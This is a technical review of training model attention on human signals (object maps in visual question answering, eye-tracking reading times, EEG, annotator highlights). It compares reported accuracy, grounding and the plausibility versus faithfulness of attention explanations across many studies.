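These results come from GQA's automatic annotations. With Das and colleagues' human maps and corrected training, VisFIS raised the share of shifted questions that passed FPVG from 21.4% to 33.5%, but accuracy barely changed, from 28.56% to 28.62%. Reich and Schultz suggest that this dataset's everyday questions depend less clearly on specific objects, and its image annotations cover only 80 kinds of object.

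### Shifted tests that models can pass without grounding

In a separate analysis, Reich and Schultz set out what a proper test of VQA should guarantee:

$$\text{correct answer} \rightarrow \text{correct reasoning} \wedge \text{correct grounding}$$

A model should be able to answer correctly only if it uses the relevant part of the image and reasons properly about it.

If a test meets this standard, no correct answer should fail FPVG, and accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that pass. Existing shifted tests are far from meeting it. On a large shifted version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but only 23.5% of questions passed FPVG, and two-thirds of its correct answers failed FPVG. Annotation gaps and lucky guesses on yes/no questions explain some of these failures, but probably not most.

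This weakens the case against "right for the right reasons" measures. They may predict accuracy on shifted tests poorly because those tests don't require the right reasons.

The test that Reich and Schultz built by editing the relevant object comes much closer to the standard. Training on corrected objects, with no grounding loss and the same answer frequencies, raised UpDn's accuracy on this test from 16.3% to 64.4%. After this training, the model answered fewer than 3% of all questions correctly without passing FPVG. A rule-based system scored 81.2%. At least for questions that ask the model to name an object, accurate inputs improved grounding more than HINT or VisFIS had in any of the earlier tests.

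### Tests on current vision-language models

Current vision-language models process whole images instead of lists of boxes, but researchers can still mask the region a question is about. In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026), masking that region lowered accuracy by about 28 points, while masking an irrelevant region of the same size had almost no effect.

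In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found a weaker dependence when they asked seven open models whether an object was present. On one benchmark, the models answered "yes" 93–99% of the time with the original images and 67–94% of the time after the researchers blacked out the object's pixels. The object's silhouette remained, so some of those answers were reasonable. But when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models they tested still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that 39% of correct answers came before the model had received the evidence it needed.

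Supervising regions can still help these models, at least when the regions are accurate. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) used an image generator to paint over one object at a time and two large models to judge the results. The regions that mattered most to both judges became the training labels. Jojic and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, to match its final-layer attention to these regions, and compared the regions with boxes that other models drew on request.

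| Source of the regions | Overlap with human marks | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Painting over objects | 0.74 | +3.47 |
| Molmo2 | 0.63 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.38 | −1.31 |
| VisCoT | 0.20 | −1.49 |

The changes are measured on new images from the same dataset, relative to training on answers only. On three other benchmarks, training on the painted-over regions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.5 points. Training on poor regions lowered accuracy, so the extra loss alone doesn't explain the gain. The sources that agreed best with people also helped most, but Jojic and colleagues measured agreement on only 50 questions and did not train on human marks or random regions.

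Human marks may not be the best labels even when they are accurate. *Foveated Reasoning* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learns to request close-ups of parts of an image. Its average accuracy was higher when it learned from boxes generated by another model than from boxes people drew. The suggested reason is that people draw tight boxes around whatever looks most relevant, while the model may do better with more of the surroundings or several separate close-ups.

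## Text classifiers trained on reading times

The VQA methods need a separate map of what matters for each training question. Text classifiers can instead use existing eye-tracking corpora, which record how long people spent on each word of newspaper articles, novels and film reviews. *Sequence classification with human attention* (Barrett, Bingel and colleagues, 2018) used these corpora to train the attention of classifiers that detect sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language. Nobody had recorded gaze on the tweets and essays to be classified, so the method relied on reading habits carrying over from one kind of text to another.

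### What a reading time measures

Reading times mostly reflect how hard a word is to process, so long, rare and unpredictable words take longer to read. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) notes that researchers therefore also use reading times to assess how readable a text is.

Some of the variation in reading times comes from the reader rather than the word. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026) describes eye movements as highly idiosyncratic and lists an attempt to infer people's native language from them. Averaging over readers removes much of this variation. Readers also see beyond the word they are looking at, so part of the time recorded on one word is spent on the next. In left-to-right text, they take in about 3–4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14–15 to the right, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional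 Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*.

Most of these influences have little to do with the label. But rare words usually carry more information than common ones, so reading times could still help a classifier attend less to "the" and "of".

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, found some direct evidence for sentiment in 400 sentences from film reviews. Adjectives, which often express the reviewer's opinion, were about twice as common among the three words people read longest as in the sentences overall. In a second corpus, whose readers were judging sentiment, the ratio was 1.76 for the readers and 2.87 for the attention of a classifier trained only on sentiment labels. A classifier with enough labels (about 9,600 sentences here) can therefore find adjectives without gaze data.

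### Alternating between labels and gaze

Barrett and colleagues' classifier is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. It produces a vector $h_i$ for each word $i$, computes a raw attention score $a_i$ from that vector, and divides by the sum of the scores to get the attention weight $\tilde{a}_i$:

$$e_i = \tanh(W_e h_i + b_e) \qquad a_i = W_a e_i + b_a \qquad \tilde{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}$$

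The weighted sum $s = \sum_i \tilde{a}_i h_i$ represents the sentence, and two more layers turn it into a prediction $y$ between 0 and 1. Every word affects the prediction through this sum, although each $h_i$ also contains information about neighboring words.

The training uses two squared errors:

$$L_{\text{sent}} = \sum_j \left(y^{(j)} - \hat{y}^{(j)}\right)^2 \qquad L_{\text{tok}} = \sum_j \sum_t \left(a^{(j)}_t - \hat{a}^{(j)}_t\right)^2 \qquad L = L_{\text{sent}} + \lambda L_{\text{tok}}$$

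Here $\hat{y}^{(j)}$ is the correct label of sentence $j$, and $\hat{a}^{(j)}_t$ is the human value for its $t$-th word. (The formula compares the human values with the raw scores, although the paper's text describes a comparison with the normalized ones.)

Each training batch comes from either the labeled sentences or the eye-tracking corpora, chosen by a weighted coin flip, so no sentence needs both a label and a gaze recording. A labeled batch trains the whole classifier with $L_{\text{sent}}$. For an eye-tracking batch, the loss measures only the mismatch between the model's attention and human attention. After training, the classifier needs no gaze data.

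Barrett and colleagues combined the Dundee and ZuCo corpora. In Dundee, ten people read 20 newspaper articles containing 2,368 sentences. From ZuCo, they took 700 sentences of film reviews and Wikipedia text, read by 12 people. Their target was the mean duration of the fixations on each word, averaged over readers and rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each corpus. They chose this measure over total reading time and number of fixations after testing all three.

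Newer corpora have far more readers but still little text. OneStop has 360 readers but only 30 newspaper articles, according to *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026).

### One sentence worked through

One of the film-review sentences in ZuCo is "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry." Zhao and colleagues published each word's share of the total reading time and of the fixations. The table compares the reading times with an invented set of attention weights. The last column divides a word's share of the time by its share of the fixations, so a value of 1 means the word's fixations were of average length for the sentence.

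| Word | Share of reading time | Model's attention | Squared difference | Relative fixation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| film | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.053 | 1.2 |
| often | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.9 |
| achieves | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| mesmerizing | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| poetry | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 1.1 |

With shares of reading time as the target, the loss is about 0.108. Half of it comes from "film", which doesn't indicate the reviewer's opinion, so correcting that weight should help. But the loss also pushes the weight of "achieves" up from 0.05 to 0.23 and lowers the weight of "mesmerizing", the clearest sign that the review is positive.

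The last column is closer to the measure that Barrett and colleagues used. "Mesmerizing" takes up a third of the reading time because people looked at it more often, not because each look was longer. Training on mean fixation duration would hardly single it out. (The values for the shortest words are very rough, because the published shares have only two decimals.)

### Results and the word-frequency control

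Barrett and colleagues compared their method with the same classifier trained on labels alone. As a control, they also replaced the fixation durations with word frequencies from the British National Corpus, reversed so that rare words got high values, and kept the loss and training schedule the same.

Each classifier's score is its F1 averaged over ten runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that were correctly flagged) with recall (the share of true cases found).

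| Test | Labels only | Word frequency | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tweets | 35.70 | 37.78 | 40.23 |
| Positive tweets | 63.63 | 64.78 | 64.96 |
| Negative text messages | 43.77 | 45.24 | 45.77 |
| Positive text messages | 57.08 | 57.45 | 58.50 |
| Grammatical errors | 83.84 | 83.89 | 84.28 |
| Abusive tweets, smaller dataset | 68.29 | 68.54 | 69.30 |
| Abusive tweets, larger dataset | 74.16 | 75.48 | 75.61 |
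| Mean | 60.92 | 61.88 | 62.67 |

Training with gaze data gave the highest score on all seven tests and raised the mean score by 1.75 points. Training with word frequency instead, which requires no eye tracker, raised the mean by 0.96 points. Nearly half of gaze's advantage over word frequency came from one test, negative tweets. On the larger abusive-language dataset, gaze beat word frequency by only 0.13 points.

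The gain persisted under a modest shift in the data. The sentiment classifiers were trained on tweets, and gaze still added 2.0 and 1.4 points when they classified text messages. None of the tests involved a known shortcut.

Word frequency is a demanding control because it carries real information about each word. It tests whether gaze adds anything beyond frequency, which is one of the main causes of long fixations. Word length and predictability also affect fixation times, and a target that combined all three might have closed more of the gap. Barrett and colleagues didn't try random or shuffled durations, so their results don't show how much of the 0.96 points depends on any information about words.

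### Significance and regularization

Barrett and colleagues report that gaze was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.01). They tested this by bootstrapping only one of the ten runs, repeatedly resampling its results to see how much the difference could vary by chance. This accounts for the choice of test sentences but not for the network's random starting values, which they say caused some of the variation between runs. They did not publish the spread across the ten runs, so it is hard to judge whether gaze's average advantage of 0.79 points over frequency is reliable.

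Tuning may also explain part of the gain over the baseline. Barrett and colleagues tried three learning rates, five values of $\lambda$ and five schedules for sampling the eye-tracking data. The gaze and frequency classifiers therefore had 75 combinations each, but only the three learning rates affect a classifier trained on labels alone. The comparison between gaze and frequency is fair in this respect because both had the same number of combinations.

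Most of the improvement was in recall, which rose from 57.23 to 59.10 on average, while precision rose from 68.05 to 69.30. Barrett and colleagues take this as a sign that human attention acts as a regularizer, keeping the network from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. Their examples fit this interpretation. The baseline concentrated on one or two stretches of a sentence and often attended to function words, whereas the gaze-trained classifier spread its attention more widely. In a tweet that began by denying sexism, the gaze-trained abuse detector gave weight to the word "BUT", which introduced the sexist part. The researchers acknowledge picking this example by hand.

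If gaze is mainly a regularizer, it only has to keep the network from relying too heavily on a few words, even if it doesn't mark the ones that matter for the task. That would help explain why mean fixation duration worked so well even though it barely distinguishes "mesmerizing" from "poetry", at least in the sentence above. The missing random control would also matter more, because random targets might regularize the network too.

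### Replacing gaze with brain signals

*Human brain activity for machine attention* (Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett, 2020) used the same architecture with EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. ZuCo's 12 readers had worn an EEG cap during the eye tracking, so the researchers could match brain activity to the word each person was looking at. They kept between 5 and 30 electrodes, chosen for how well they distinguished ordinary reading from searching for a particular relation, and used the strongest signal among them as the attention target for each word.

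The 14 versions tested differed in the number of electrodes, the frequency of the brain waves and the reading task. The table gives F1 for detecting relations between entities in two datasets and for detecting names in a third. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

| Attention target | Relations, SemEval | Relations, Wikipedia | Names, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.56 | 54.67 | 74.72 |
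| Word frequency | 66.52 | 60.64 | 77.61 |
| Gaze | 68.62 | 58.75 | 77.33 |
| EEG, best version for each dataset | 71.34 | 60.74 | 77.63 |
| EEG, average of 14 versions | 70.20 | 55.05 | 77.33 |

Gaze did worse than word frequency on two of the three datasets, and both did worse than no supervision on SemEval. So the advantage gaze had over frequency in 2018 didn't carry over to these tasks.

Muttenthaler and colleagues emphasize that the best of the 14 EEG versions beat every alternative. But a different version was best on each dataset, and choosing the best of 14 favors EEG over gaze and frequency, which had one version each. The average EEG version did slightly worse than no supervision on SemEval and only slightly better on Wikipedia, whose test set has just 354 sentences. The gaze and frequency targets covered more than ten times as many sentences as the EEG targets, which put EEG at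 a disadvantage.

On OntoNotes, all 16 targets raised F1 by 2.4 to 2.9 points. The extra loss itself probably produced most of this gain, because signals as different as brain waves, fixation durations and word frequencies are unlikely to hold the same amount of useful information about names. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't include a random target, which would have tested this explanation.

### Pretrained language models

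Barrett and colleagues' classifiers started with word vectors trained on large amounts of unlabeled text, but they had to learn how words combine from only about 5,500 to 29,000 labeled sentences per task. BERT and similar models also learn how words combine from vast amounts of text before they are trained on labels, so they may benefit less from human reading data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training a small classifier to predict gaze as a second task raised its F1 on the ZuCo reviews from 65.92 to as much as 68.71. BERT reached 72.54 without gaze data. The measured gain from gaze may also be too high, because the gaze data came from the same corpora as the test sentences.

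*Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding* (Deng, Prasse and colleagues, 2023) added gaze to BERT without an attention loss. It used scanpaths, which record the order in which a reader fixates the words, including skips and returns. A generator trained on recordings of 69 readers predicts a scanpath for any sentence. The model puts BERT's word vectors in that order and passes them through a small recurrent network, which classifies the text. Training on the task's labels also adjusts the generator, so its scanpaths can drift from human reading if that improves classification.

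Their first test was sentiment classification on about 1,000 sentences for which real scanpaths exist.

| Model | F1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 82.93 | 2.26 |
| Human scanpaths | 85.81 | 1.16 |
| Synthetic scanpaths | 85.35 | 1.77 |
| Synthetic, generator not adjusted to the task | 84.52 | 1.79 |
| Synthetic, generator never trained on gaze | 85.03 | 1.60 |

The last row is the closest thing to a control in this work. A generator that had never trained on human eye movements produced 2.10 of the 2.42 points gained with synthetic scanpaths. The remaining 0.32 points are much smaller than the standard errors, though Deng and colleagues cite them as evidence that training on gaze matters. Most of the gain could come from the added recurrent network or from averaging predictions over seven scanpaths per sentence.

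They also tested the model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, with different amounts of training data. Here they compared it only with BERT.

| Training examples per task | BERT | With synthetic scanpaths |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60.50 | 62.75 |
| 500 | 67.23 | 68.64 |
| 1,000 | 70.49 | 71.78 |
| All (2,500 to 392,000) | 78.54 | 78.51 |

The benefit shrinks as the amount of labeled data grows, and it disappears with the full datasets. This fits Barrett and Hollenstein's argument that eye tracking could make up for a shortage of annotations. But even with 200 examples, the scanpaths lowered the score on two of the eight tasks. With the full datasets, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 53.9 to 50.2 when scanpaths were added, which makes sense because reordering the words obscures the grammar.

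*From Human Reading to NLM Understanding* (2025) also found no gain with full datasets. Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict the reading times of 12 people who had read an Agatha Christie novel, with a separate model for each reader. They tried seven ways of combining this with training on ten language tasks. The model averaged 0.83 without gaze data and 0.82 with the best of the seven. Alternating between gaze and task data, much as Barrett and colleagues had done, gave 0.81.

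Gaze training with the alternating method raised the correlation between the last layer's attention and human reading times to 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the model trained only on the tasks. Dini and colleagues present the result as a success because the model became more human-like and lost little accuracy. The next section discusses whether such attention explains a classifier's decisions better.

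Other researchers do report gains. Some add gaze to the transformer's attention, for instance to its key vectors, as *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes. *Gaze-infused BERT* (2024), which adds gaze during self-attention, reports beating its baselines on 15 datasets. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, added gaze to training on human preferences and improved grammaticality judgments on CoLA, the same dataset on which Deng and colleagues' scanpaths and Dini and colleagues' gaze training had lowered scores. The effect of gaze on a task therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers add it.

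Matching human reading too closely can make a language model worse. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models so that the words they assigned low probability were the words people read slowly. The better the models predicted reading times, the worse they did on language tasks and at predicting new text. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports a similar decline after training on the slowdowns that misleading sentences cause. The perplexity of a small GPT-2 model, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose from 53 to 80. The title of *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests a reason, since n-gram models predict each word from only the few before it. These experiments changed the models' predictions, not just their attention, so they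 don't rule out a more limited use of gaze.

### Reward models for chatbots

Researchers working with large language models have mostly added gaze to reward models, which learn to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Developers use these predictions to train the chatbot. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which predicts how long people would look at each word of a prompt and response. A small network turns these predicted viewing times into vectors, which the reward model receives along with the text. The paper reports accuracy gains of more than 10%.

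Lee and colleagues modified this method to reflect the fact that readers take in several words at once. They spread the predicted reading time of each token $j$ (a word or part of one) over its neighbors $i$ in proportion to

$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the spread. It takes one value to the left of the token and another to the right, and the model learns both during training. They tested several versions with Llama 3 8B, an open model that was small and dated by 2026, on a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of six runs.

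| Spread of the predicted reading time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GazeReward's approach) | 69.23 ± 4.92 |
| Even, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.18 ± 1.15 |
| Fixed curve, four times wider on the right | 71.46 ± 2.28 |
| Learned curve, same width on both sides | 74.19 ± 1.86 |
| Learned curve, separate widths | 74.81 ± 1.32 |

The full method gained 5.6 points, but the asymmetry that makes it resemble human reading accounts for only 0.6 of them, less than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues accept that asymmetry can't explain the whole gain. They also point out that the learned curves usually extended farther to the right, as human vision does in reading. But on one of the three datasets, the curve extended farther to the left, and accuracy still rose by 3.2 points.

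All these comparisons are between different ways of using gaze. Lee and colleagues report no reward model trained on the text alone, and none that received shuffled reading times. Both would be especially useful here because no one's gaze was recorded on these responses. A separate model calculates the reading times from the same text that the reward model already has, so they contain no information about how a particular person reacted to a response. They could still help by passing on general patterns learned from real readers, but the gain could also have come from the smoothing or the additional input.

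## BERT with supervised attention: plausibility and faithfulness measured apart

Dini and colleagues made a language model's attention more like human reading without making the model more accurate. The training might still be worthwhile if it made the attention a better explanation of the model's decisions. That depends on whether the model reduced the attention loss by relying more on the words people attend to, or only by changing its attention weights.

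### How attention can change while the model stays the same

Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned a shortcut: reviews that mention Hitchcock are usually positive. It reads a review containing the words "Hitchcock" and "superb". Its early layers copy the signal from "Hitchcock" into the state (the list of numbers) that represents "superb", so both states carry the value 2. The last attention layer adds up the states using weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

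$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2$$

People highlight "superb", so attention supervision moves the weights to 0.2 and 0.8:

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2$$

| | Before supervision | After supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Hitchcock" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attention to "superb" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Score for "positive" | 2 | 2 |
| Score with "Hitchcock" deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Score with "superb" deleted | 2 | 2 |

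Deleting "Hitchcock" leaves no signal to copy, so the score falls to zero with either set of weights. Deleting "superb" does not change the score, because all the attention then goes to "Hitchcock". The supervised attention marks the word a person would choose, but the model still relies entirely on the director's name.

This works only because the two states have the same value. If their values were 2 and 0, the new weights would cut the score from 1.8 to 0.4, and the model would have to change something else to give the same answer.

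BERT can copy information between words in each of its 12 layers, which have 12 attention heads each. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that this deep mixing makes attention less plausible. Such mixing also seems to make attention a worse guide to how much each word influences the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found a rank correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews of about 0.37 when a recurrent network mixed the words, and about 0.65 when each state came from a single word.

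### The dispute over attention as explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's experiment with substituted attention weights separates the weights from the network that learned to compute them. Finding different weights for each text that leave a trained model's prediction unchanged doesn't show that any real model would produce those weights.

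Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy an ordinary classifier's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the ordinary classifier. The distance between their attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a network can learn very different attention and still classify equally well, although they found this harder to achieve than Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

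The alternative weights did worse when Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to weight the words in a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. The simple classifier's F1 was 0.700 with the alternative weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with weights from the ordinary classifier, so ordinary attention contains information about which words are useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

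Attention supervision closely resembles their experiment because it also keeps the predictions accurate while moving attention, in this case toward a human map. Jain and Wallace had suggested tying attention to human highlights as a promising way to make it more informative, but a network that can move its attention this freely may match the highlights without using the highlighted words to make its predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful explanations should prefer attention to methods designed to measure each word's influence.

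### BERT trained on eye tracking and brain activity

In *Relation Classification with Cognitive Attention Supervision*, McGuire and Tomuro (2021) trained BERT to identify relations such as "employer" or "birthplace" in biographical sentences from ZuCo. Unlike Barrett and colleagues, they had gaze recordings for the sentences they classified.

BERT adds a special token at the start of each text and classifies the text from that token's final state. McGuire and Tomuro averaged the attention from this start token over the 12 heads and used KL divergence to bring it closer to the readers' total reading times, their EEG signals or both. As a control, they drew random values from the same range as the real ones.

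The overlap column shows how often the model's top word was also the one people read longest, with a deduction when the model gave that word too little weight.

| Attention target | Accuracy | Overlap with gaze on the top word (%) | Divergence from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| Eye tracking | 0.87 | 26.1 | 0.04 |
| EEG | 0.86 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.86 | 18.5 | 0.05 |
| Random eye tracking | 0.85 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
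| Random EEG | 0.86 | 9.3 | 0.07 |
| Random values for both | 0.87 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

Training attention on eye-tracking data brought it much closer to the human data but left accuracy about the same. None of the differences in accuracy from plain BERT is statistically significant. However, the test set had only 57 phrases, so each phrase changes accuracy by 1.75 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

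The divergence column is misleading on its own, because random targets reduced divergence almost as much as real gaze did. McGuire and Tomuro divided each reading time by the longest in the sentence before applying a softmax, so the largest target weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. All such targets are fairly flat, so a model can get close to any of them by spreading its attention evenly. The overlap on the top word is better evidence that BERT learned something about reading. That overlap may still be inflated, since the 566 phrases came from 300 sentences and some sentences probably contributed phrases to both the training and test sets.

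McGuire and Tomuro emphasize that the supervised models made different mistakes from plain BERT. Training on eye tracking corrected 7% of plain BERT's errors, compared with 3% for the random version. But plain BERT made only about seven errors per run, so both figures amount to less than one phrase per run. McGuire and Tomuro did not test whether the supervised models' attention was more faithful.

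### Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness score, the drop in the model's confidence when the explanation's words are deleted, has a counterpart called sufficiency:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is again the probability of the predicted class given the full text, and $m(r)_j$ is its probability given only the words in the explanation.

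Suppose a model gives a post a probability of 0.80 of being offensive, and its explanation consists of five words. If the probability falls to 0.35 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.45. If the probability is 0.74 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.06. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the metric's name, low sufficiency. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the five words alone than with the whole post.

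In the Hitchcock example, if we compute comprehensiveness from the score instead of a probability, the most attended word has a comprehensiveness of 2 before supervision and 0 afterward. The model behaves the same way, but its explanation has become more plausible and less faithful.

### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) measured accuracy, bias, plausibility and faithfulness separately on the same models. Its dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. For posts labeled hate speech or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average about 5.5 of a post's roughly 23 words.

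To make a training target, Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' highlights and applied a softmax adjusted to concentrate weight on the highlighted words. Normal posts had no highlights, so every word got the same weight. The loss compared these targets with the start token's attention in BERT's last layer. Mathew and colleagues also trained a recurrent network with a single attention layer in the same way.

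The table shows the results with and without the highlights. The bias score measures how well a model separates toxic posts from normal ones when both mention a particular community, such as women or Muslims (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It combines the results for all communities, giving the most weight to the worst ones. Plausibility is the F1 between the model's top five words and the highlighted ones. Mathew and colleagues chose those five words either by attention or with LIME, which deletes random groups of words and estimates each word's influence from how the output changes.

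| Model | Top words chosen by | Accuracy | Bias score | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, labels only | Attention | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, highlights | Attention | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, highlights | Attention | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
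| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, highlights | LIME | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

In the recurrent network, supervising attention with the highlights made it much more plausible, but comprehensiveness barely changed and sufficiency got worse. A person comparing the supervised and unsupervised attention maps would probably prefer the supervised one, even though it is no better a guide to what the model used.

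With supervised attention, BERT's accuracy and bias score improved, but its attention became less plausible and less faithful on both measures. The drop in plausibility is odd because the attention loss should have raised it. Mathew and colleagues chose the weight of that loss to maximize classification performance, which may partly explain the drop.

Training on the highlights seems to have made BERT depend more heavily on a few words. Deleting the five words LIME picked lowered the model's confidence by 0.500, up from 0.436 before this training. But the words LIME picked matched the highlights slightly less well after training.

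The gain in the bias score is the most useful result. Mathew and colleagues credit it to highlights that include the names of communities, but they did not train on random or shuffled highlights for comparison. Their attention targets also contain information about the label, because they are spread evenly across the words of normal posts and concentrated on particular words in the others. The attention loss therefore gives the model a second training signal for telling the classes apart, even if the highlights mark the wrong words.

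### Supervising a single attention head

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) achieved a large rise in plausibility, which Mathew and colleagues had not. They supervised one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and only on hateful and offensive posts. Plausibility reached 0.651. Accuracy was 0.696, about the same as for Mathew and colleagues' two versions of BERT.

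Eilertsen and colleagues report mixed faithfulness scores, although they describe the resulting explanations as more faithful. Compared with Mathew and colleagues' plain BERT, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417. These are separate implementations, so small differences may mean little. On a Portuguese dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the supervised head and 0.909 for LIME explanations of the same kind of model trained without highlights.

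Their other experiments suggest that the supervised head has little effect on the classification. The results were similar whichever head they supervised in layers 6 to 11. Raising the weight of the attention loss from 0 to 100 increased a stricter measure of overlap with the highlights from 0.019 to 0.572, yet classification F1 stayed nearly constant.

In one of their examples, a post used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The model correctly classified the post as normal, but the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur. A moderator who saw that attention map would reasonably expect the opposite decision.

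*X-MuTeST* (2026) supervises weights that are further removed from BERT's own attention. It computes them from the similarity between each word's state and the start token's state, and trains them to match highlights in Hindi, Telugu and English. The model can match the highlights without changing the weights BERT uses to combine words.

### Problems with the deletion tests

Deleting words often leaves a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may change for that reason. As with images, deletion can also miss redundant evidence. *Learning to Explain* (2026) cites both problems and proposes relying on plausibility instead for high-stakes uses. In the Hitchcock example, though, plausibility would favor the worse explanation.

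Another problem with sufficiency is that it mainly measures how the rest of the text affects the prediction, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025). Kamp and colleagues calculated sufficiency for human highlights in six datasets and expected low values to indicate informative highlights. But the models were generally more accurate on the tenth of examples with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. In one film review, for instance, a model was more confident of positive sentiment when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence. Eilertsen and colleagues' negative sufficiency could likewise mean that the rest of the post distracts the model, whether or not its attention is faithful.

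### Checking with measures the training did not target

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) avoided deletion. They reasoned that if supervision makes a classifier rely more on the highlighted words, estimates of reliance other than the one in the loss should also move toward the highlights.

They trained a relative of BERT on sentences from film reviews and averaged the results over 15 runs. Besides the top layer's attention, they used three measures that follow information through the whole network. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, and DecompX traces each word's contribution to the output. The first four columns of numbers show how well each measure ranks highlighted words above the rest (50 is a random order and 100 is perfect). The last column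 averages the published scores over four other review datasets.

| Measure in the loss | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
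| Input × gradient, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Attention supervision more than doubled the agreement between attention and the highlights but left the other three measures almost unchanged. A further measure, ALTI, rose modestly from 59.0 to 64.5. The effect was confined to the top layer. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the model still uses other words in lower layers, where the loss does not measure it.

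The "strict" versions forced the loss on the highlights nearly to its minimum. When attention was supervised this way, little else changed still. With rollout or input × gradient, every measure moved toward the highlights, so the model probably relied on them more. But F1 fell by about 3 points on the same dataset and by 2 to 8 points on the others.

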